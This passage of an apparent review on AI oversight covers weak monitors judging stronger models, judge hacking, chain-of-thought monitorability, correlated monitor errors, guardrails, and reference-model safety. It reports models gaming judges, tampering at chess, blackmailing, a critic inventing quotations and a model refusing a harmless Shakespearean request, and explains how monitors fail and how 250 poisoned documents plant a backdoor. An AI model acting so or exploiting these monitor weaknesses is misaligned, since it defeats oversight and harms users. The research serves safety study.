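| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The debate figure is barely above the 50% expected from guessing. All four figures come from fitted curves rather than observed games at that gap, and the models behaved deceptively only because they were prompted to.

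The estimates also assume the best number of steps in nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so adding steps helps only when the task favours the overseer. Suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage against an equally capable model, and each extra point of general ability adds a point in either role. Against a model 400 points more capable, a single step succeeds 50% of the time, while each of two 200-point steps succeeds 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. Without the initial advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps 6%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using protocols for overseeing more capable systems in production.

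*The Oversight Gap* (2026) suggests that some monitoring failures have little to do with general ability. Nine language models tried to detect a leak that was, in its plainest form, a mismatch between types. A 20-line program could detect it perfectly, but the models averaged 60.9%, not far above chance. More capable models did no better, although a sample of nine could reveal only a large effect. When told what to compare, the same models scored at least 99.7%. The paper concludes that most, but not all, of the shortfall comes from something other than capability.

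Ability matters more when the monitor has to understand the work itself. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a judge picked the better of two answers 87.7% of the time on requests where it could improve a flawed answer unaided, and 72.2% of the time on requests where it could not.

A critic can make up for some of a judge's weakness. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared judges of 35 and 122 billion parameters on programming problems. The larger judge scored 0.11 to 0.14 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 when only one model argued for a solution, but the two judges did equally well when a second model argued against it. Critics can also mislead a judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a critic trained against a deliberately weakened judge routinely invented quotations from its opponent.

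### Training against the monitor

A monitor's verdicts become less reliable if developers also use them as the training reward. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on school mathematics, rewarding it when a frozen judge marked its answer correct. The judge was given the problem and the model's solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results on test problems before training and after 150 steps.

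| Frozen judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |

The two 7B judges differed widely, so size alone is a poor guide to how reliable a judge will remain. The Qwen 7B judge accepted a larger policy's fluent solution, whose only mistake was adding 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Every judge in the table was larger than the model it judged. Wang tested only one judge smaller than its policy, and that judge solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the experiment is weak evidence about much weaker monitors.

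### Reading the stronger model's reasoning

A weaker monitor has an easier job if the stronger model writes out its reasoning. One agent imported a secret key and called this cheating in its reasoning, which a weaker monitor could recognize even if it might not understand a complicated program. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measured whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several frontier models scored high on both, but the test did not cover models that deliberately evade monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that a monitor's accuracy alone does not show whether it would prevent harm, particularly from a model trying to evade it.

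More capable models do not reliably write reasoning that is easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that the correlation between capability and monitorability was positive on some tasks and negative on others. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), monitoring works when training keeps the information a monitor needs in the reasoning, in a form the monitor can use. The paper's method trains for this without feedback from any monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. The method substantially restored monitorability in test models whose reasoning had become less informative, for example through compression.

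### Errors that the monitor shares

Suppose 1% of a model's actions are harmful and the monitor misses 10% of these, whatever their cause. Then 0.1% of all actions are harmful and pass review. But if the monitor shares the blind spot that caused the harmful actions, nearly all of the 1% pass. Testing the monitor on harmful examples from other sources would give a miss rate of 10% in both cases, so it would not reveal the difference.

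Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how similar two models' mistakes are. Accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each 80% accurate on questions with four options, and each always puts all its probability on one option. If their errors were independent, they would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option 1.3% of the time, so they would be expected to agree on 65.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 85%, CAPA is 0.197/0.347, or about 0.57. A score of 0 means they agree no more than chance would produce, and 1 is the maximum. When models are less certain, the formula uses the probabilities they give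 to each option.

Nine judge models then marked other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher its marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflects real accuracy, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

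Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that mistakes were more alike among more capable models, even those from different developers. A newer monitor might therefore understand more of what it reviews but be more likely to share the new model's errors. These results are correlations, and the similarity scores come only from multiple-choice questions.

Adding more monitors helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges, which makes the panel worth about

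9 / (1 + 8 · 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes

All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. With the same correlation, two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful actions would let about 4.5% of those actions past both of them, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Using monitors from different companies may not solve this, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found judges from different providers about as correlated as judges from the same one. An older version of the monitored model is a particularly doubtful choice, because the newer model may have inherited its flaws.

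### How a frozen monitor ages

The models and tasks that a frozen monitor reviews change over time. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) trained judges on the responses of one generation of models and tested them on others. Most had difficulty judging newer models' responses but found older models' responses relatively easy. All did somewhat worse on questions they had not seen in training.

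Developers may not notice that a monitor is missing more harmful actions if they keep using the same test. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of harmful actions on familiar tasks and 60% on a new kind of task. Once the new kind accounts for 30% of harmful actions, the monitor misses 25% overall, but the original test still gives 10%. New styles of reasoning can have the same effect, because a monitor tested on full sentences may not understand the terse notes a newer model has learned to write.

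False alarms can increase as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that judges underrate models more accurate than themselves. If a monitor flags more and more good work that it doesn't understand, developers will be tempted to raise the alarm threshold, which would let more harmful actions pass.

In the shelf-life study, continued training on both older and newer responses gave the judges a better balance between the two. But an updated monitor is a new model, and its predecessor's record is only indirect evidence about it, so developers would have to measure its misses and false alarms again on cases with known answers.

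### A cautious predictor as guardrail

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that blocks an action when its probability of harm could be too high. They compare it to a committee whose members hold different theories about the world, one of which is right. If the committee uses its highest estimate of harm, it cannot underestimate the danger, whereas if it averages the estimates, the majority can outvote the member who is right.

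The guardrail takes the highest estimate from any plausible theory. It judges plausibility by the same test as the pessimistic imitator, in which a smaller α admits more theories.

| Theory | Weight given the evidence | Probability that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.25 | 2% |
| C | 0.05 | 60% |

The weighted average is 3.6%. With α at 0.01, all three theories are plausible and the guardrail's estimate is 60%. With α at 0.1, theory C drops out and the estimate is only 2%, which would be disastrous if C were right. Bengio and colleagues prove that

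true probability of harm ≤ highest probability under any plausible theory

holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is less than δ times the true theory's initial weight, which again is unknown. If it were one in a million, 99% confidence would require α below one in 100 million, and the guardrail would have to consider many more alarming theories.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a reward is too high. With α near zero, the guardrail prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action, so the agent earned little. With α near 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. The limit on risk per action also matters, since an agent that takes a 10% risk at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of causing an explosion. They leave open how to limit overcaution, how to compute the estimates efficiently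 for realistic problems, and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in a learned estimator.

The bound assumes an estimator that reports risks honestly. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how training might produce one. The training data would distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain people's statements rather than imitate them. Training would also never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. A separate program would withhold an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it raises the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount. For instance, raising the probability of harm from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 adds about 2.3 to its log-odds.

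Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a predictor that is dangerous despite this check:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of randomly initialized predictors with the same training loss, and C is the most that training can multiply the share in any group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. A quantilizer enforces a similar cap on probability ratios by construction, but here a small C is an assumption. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards those errors. They give no numerical estimate of either, and acknowledge that their formal condition on training is hard to test from a model's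 behaviour.

Critics on alignment forums doubt that a system can learn causes without acting on the world. Others reply that it could learn a good deal from the order of events and from people's causal explanations. Critics also point out that an honest answer to a question like how to cure cancer might be a plan that involves building a dangerous agent. The guardrail is meant to withhold such answers, but someone has to define harm first. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm that could withstand optimization would arguably solve alignment by itself. They say theirs need not be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and not the predictor's training.

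Another objection is that a predictor might contain knowledge that never appears in its output. The predictor is designed to write out its intermediate assumptions in ordinary language and give each a probability, which makes some hidden reasoning easier to detect. Bengio and colleagues accept that beliefs that can't be put into words could still go unnoticed.

In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to the project (LawZero, 2026). According to The Logic, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that can be attached to existing models. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the predictor ideal for monitoring frontier systems. However, the safety argument covers only goals that arise within the predictor, not honest mistakes or adversarial queries. A model trying to get past its monitor would have a strong reason to produce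 adversarial queries.

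## How safe are the reference models themselves?

Calling a reference model safe can mean that it is unlikely to plan harm, that it is unlikely to help a user who wants to do harm, or that nobody has planted hidden behaviour in it. A base model that plans nothing may still write out dangerous instructions, and a chat model that refuses to write them may contain a backdoor. The kind of safety needed also depends on how the reference model is used. A model that would explain burglary to anyone who asked could still be good at recognizing burglary as a monitor, but if it were the reference for a KL penalty, the penalty would help to preserve that willingness in the new model.

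### Base models asked for harmful help

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) states that base models do not refuse harmful requests. Even so, their activations already separated harmful requests from harmless ones, along the same direction that controls refusal in chat models. Safety training seems to connect this existing signal to refusal rather than create it.

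Some newer base models refuse most harmful requests. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) put 200 such requests directly to three base models. Qwen refused 97.5%, Llama 47.5% and Ministral 29.5%. A likely reason for the refusals is that developers now filter pretraining text or add examples of safe behaviour to it. Experiments show that these changes can make base models safer. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), a standard base model gave harmful completions to 44% of unsafe prompts, compared with 11% for a model with safety-oriented pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added reflections on safety during pretraining, which cut the success rate of attacks on a base model from 9.89% to 2.92%, or to 1.01% in a second version of the method.

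These rates can depend on details that shouldn't matter. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports a test of the OLMo-3-7B base model on 200 unsafe prompts, with the first few characters of each answer supplied. The share of harmful answers was 42.4% with one opening and 0.2% with another that differed only in spacing. If developers allow no response to become more than 100 times as likely as under the reference, a harmful-answer rate of 0.2% could rise to 20%, and a rate of 42.4% could rise to 100%. The guarantee therefore depends on which opening people happened to test.

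### Text about AI in the pretraining data

There is much less evidence on whether base models would plan harm, partly because tests with tools and long tasks need a model that follows instructions. The most careful study, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), uses written scenarios instead. It tests whether models learn how an AI behaves from what people write about AI, much of which describes deception and takeovers. The researchers pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. For one version, they replaced most of that text with other text. For two others, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and behave badly in one version and well in the other.

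Each model then answered 4,174 questions. Each question describes a situation, such as designing a successor model, and offers an aligned action and a misaligned one that would serve many possible goals. The invented documents covered the situations in the first column of results but not those in the second.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, situations not covered |
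|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the 45% for ordinary text shows a weak preference for good conduct. The filtered model's lower rate suggests that ordinary writing about AI makes misaligned choices somewhat more likely, but adding more bad examples had little or no further effect. Good examples had by far the largest effect. However, choosing between two described actions is close to predicting how such a story ends, so a model could do well on these questions without behaving the same way when it has tools and a task.

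Much of the difference survived when Tice and colleagues put all four models through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When a system prompt also asked for helpful, honest and harmless conduct, the model with ordinary pretraining chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the one pretrained with good examples 9%. But the model pretrained on extra stories about bad AI ended up better aligned than the one with ordinary pretraining, so a base model's score does not reliably predict how aligned the models trained from it will be.

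Developers can also add the good examples only in a final stage, about 1% of base training. Models trained this way made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, against 13.2% when the examples were present throughout. Average performance on seven ability benchmarks fell by two to four percentage points. The good examples did not protect the models from emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once and did not test reinforcement learning, which would be the hardest test of whether the effect lasts.

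### Chat models and their earlier versions

Aligned chat models look better, at least in published agentic tests. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B Instruct used blackmail in fewer than 3% of runs of a scenario that tempts models to do so, and never schemed in a separate set of tests. Fine-tuning on examples of tool use made it more likely to leak information. The leak rate rose to at least 7.3%, and was higher still after training on examples from which the researchers had removed the harmful actions. Developers who train a chat model to use tools should therefore retest it before freezing it as a reference.

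A chat model can refuse harmful requests and still cheat. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, had Qwen3.6-27B play chess against an engine it could beat only by tampering with the game. Without any further training, the model tried to tamper in 10.9% of games. If developers used it as the reference model for training on a task that rewards winning, a policy that always tried to tamper would have a KL divergence from it of only about 2.2 nats.

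Safety training also leaves some of the earlier model's behavior in place. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, April 2026) examines a method in which a stronger model reasons about how a safety policy applies to a request, and a student model learns to imitate that reasoning. The six students started as small chat models such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the paper calls "base models" although they had already been instruction-tuned. The trained students still answered some requests unsafely, but for many of those requests, more than half of eight new attempts were safe.

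The trained model was closer to the earlier model on unsafe answers than on safe ones. The average KL divergence per token between the two models was lower, and their internal states were more alike. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore chose, from eight answers, the one on which the trained model's internal state was least like the earlier model's. This reduced the success rate of attacks by an average of 28%, 31% and 35% on three benchmarks, but lowered scores by about 8% in school mathematics and 11% in general knowledge. Selecting by KL divergence worked less well and lowered those scores by about 30% and 36%.

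This is the opposite of what the safety assumption predicts, since closeness to the older model was associated with unsafe answers. A KL penalty towards that model would have favoured those answers. The finding seems specific to this kind of reasoning training, because the same selection made almost no difference when the researchers compared pretrained models with their ordinary instruction-tuned versions. It is also a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the unsafe answers came from the earlier model. Still, a checkpoint from before safety training is a poor anchor for preserving safety.

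### Planted behaviour

Good average behaviour is weak evidence of how a model behaves after a secret trigger. Anyone can publish text on the web, and pretraining datasets contain too much of it for anyone to read it all. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that an attacker can plant a trigger without controlling a fixed percentage of that text, so the attacker doesn't have to write more for every larger model.

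In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

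The result is narrow because writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a harmful action in a particular situation may take more examples to teach. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic safety training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. But when they fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

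Spot checks of the data would rarely catch a backdoor planted with only 250 poisoned documents. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, the largest of these datasets would hold about 260 million documents, and someone who read a million at random would expect to find about one poisoned document. A KL penalty doesn't help either. Training prompts will almost never contain the trigger, so nothing pushes the new model to lose the backdoor. If the trigger did appear, the penalty would work against removing the backdoor, as it does with any strong habit of the reference model.

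### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A reference can also acquire bad traits by accident, from data that looks harmless to reviewers. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to love owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and trained a student model on those numbers. As Dubiński and colleagues recount, the student also came to prefer owls, but only if both models derived from the same base model. Researchers call this subliminal learning. Students also inherited misalignment from misaligned teachers in this way.

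A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose a model has one numerical output, and the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change Δ, which produces the trait. For some unrelated input, let g be the gradient of the output, which records how the output responds to each weight. The two models' outputs on that input then differ by about g · Δ. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

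step = η · (g · Δ) · g

and the part of this movement that points in the teacher's direction is proportional to

step · Δ = η · (g · Δ)² ≥ 0

The step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. If the student had started from different weights, its gradient would differ and the product could be negative. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers a similar explanation, that the two models must share the internal structures linking a trait to small shifts in the numbers.

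In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the teacher and student models need to share. They trained small base models on numbers generated by teachers with a favourite animal, then compared these students with controls whose teachers had none. The table gives results for 160-million-parameter models.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among those |
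|---|---|---|
| The whole base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

So a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary, but transfer is much weaker without it.

A frozen reference usually scores text instead of writing it, but scoring can also pass on traits. In a second set of experiments, Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation on ordinary text, which reduces the same KL divergence that the usual penalty limits. The teacher's preference for an animal passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different base models. This is easier to explain than transfer through numbers, because the teacher's probabilities include those of the animal's name. When distillation used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, excluding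 animal names from the calculation greatly reduced the transfer but did not always eliminate it.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found the same for misalignment in chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Students became more misaligned when a misaligned teacher only scored their own text than when they imitated its answers. An aligned teacher could also restore alignment in a misaligned student. A policy that starts as a copy of its reference already has the reference's traits, so these results matter most when the policy starts from a different model, as it often does in distillation.

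*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that transfer through numbers disappeared when training updated all the weights instead of a small adapter, and usually weakened or vanished when the system prompt changed. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that the loss of transfer under full fine-tuning depended on the amount of data. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

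Feng and colleagues had expected that limiting change would limit the transfer, but penalties on changes to the weights made it stronger. A larger β in DPO, which holds the student closer to its reference, also made it stronger when the training pairs were ones that a love of owls would favour. Yanagisawa and colleagues had found that an early KL penalty blocked an unwanted preference for French, so the effect must depend on the penalty and the setting. Feng and colleagues also chose the learning rates that gave the most transfer, so their results are better evidence that this can happen than that it usually does.

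The traits can be more complex than a favourite animal. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and never on prompts with male names. Another student, trained on number sequences from a teacher that cheats at chess, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games. Students of comparable teachers without that tendency tried to cheat in at most 7.3%.

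Developers often train an SFT model on answers that another model wrote. If an older model from the same family wrote them, the SFT model may inherit that model's flaws even if every answer passed review. Once developers freeze the SFT model as a reference, later policies start with those flaws, and the penalty for diverging from the reference helps preserve them.

### The case for base models

A base model is trained only to predict text, so it has never been rewarded for gaming a grader, whereas a chat model may have learned during reinforcement learning that fooling the grader works. A base model's failures also look erratic. If some spacing raises a model's rate of harmful answers from 0.2% to 42.4%, the model is probably not pursuing a goal. The near-random choices of the ordinary model in Tice and colleagues' test are consistent with this. Scattered errors do less damage over a long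 task than errors that all serve one purpose.

This advantage shrinks when developers use the base model as an anchor for strong optimization, because optimization reinforces whichever erratic responses score well until they become consistent. For example, the agent trained against Mixtral learned to stay silent. Erratic failures are easier to tolerate in a model that acts or judges without further training.

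We can also infer less from a model being a "base model" than we once could. Pretraining data now includes a lot of text written by chat models, and a base model that refuses 97.5% of harmful requests has presumably learned from examples of refusals. If some of that text came from models that had learned to game rewards, the experiments on subliminal learning suggest that the base model could learn the same tendency, most easily if it is closely related to those models.

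### Ways to earn trust in a reference

To make a reference model safer, developers can start with its pretraining data. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding examples of good conduct worked much better than removing text about AI, and it doesn't require searching the whole dataset. But a model can also be too cautious. *Beyond Safe Data* describes a model called SafeLM that refused to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style because this was "not appropriate". A policy anchored to such a model would tend to refuse similar requests.

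Filters that judge a text's meaning cannot remove a trait carried by numbers, so developers also need to know where the data came from. For text written by a model, they would record which model wrote it, what that model was trained on, and which base model it came from. Testing the behaviour of the model that wrote the text, called the teacher, does not fully replace these records. Tang and colleagues built teachers with about equally strong preferences, but the teachers passed them on to very different degrees, depending on where in their training documents the preferences were stated.

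The next step is to test the reference before freezing it, in the form in which it will be used. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, give a good example. Their teacher is a frozen copy of the student with an added safety instruction that the student doesn't see, and it scores the student's answers token by token. Before training, they measured

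flip rate = share of harmful requests on which the instruction turns the frozen model's unsafe answer into a safe one

Three instructions were tested on each of three models, with flip rates from 9% to 78%. For every model, a higher flip rate meant a less harmful student after training, with no increase in needless refusals. Three instructions would fall in this order by chance one time in six for a single model, but only one time in 216 for all three. The test requires no training, so developers can reject a weak teacher without first training a student.

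Such tests should also vary the prompt's format, because a little spacing changed OLMo's answers so much. They will still miss a backdoor if nobody tries its trigger. Researchers can use model diffing to look for one, but only if a clean earlier version of the model exists.

Using several reference models of different origin guards against some of the problems that testing misses. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences did not transfer through numbers between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction, so a second reference from an unrelated family is unlikely to have picked up the same trait that way. Traits can pass between families more easily through ordinary text. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a preference transferred between model families through filtered answers, apparently because the answers still contained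 faint clues to it.

Models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. If the developers of two reference models collected the same poisoned web pages for training, the second model may add almost no protection against the resulting backdoor.
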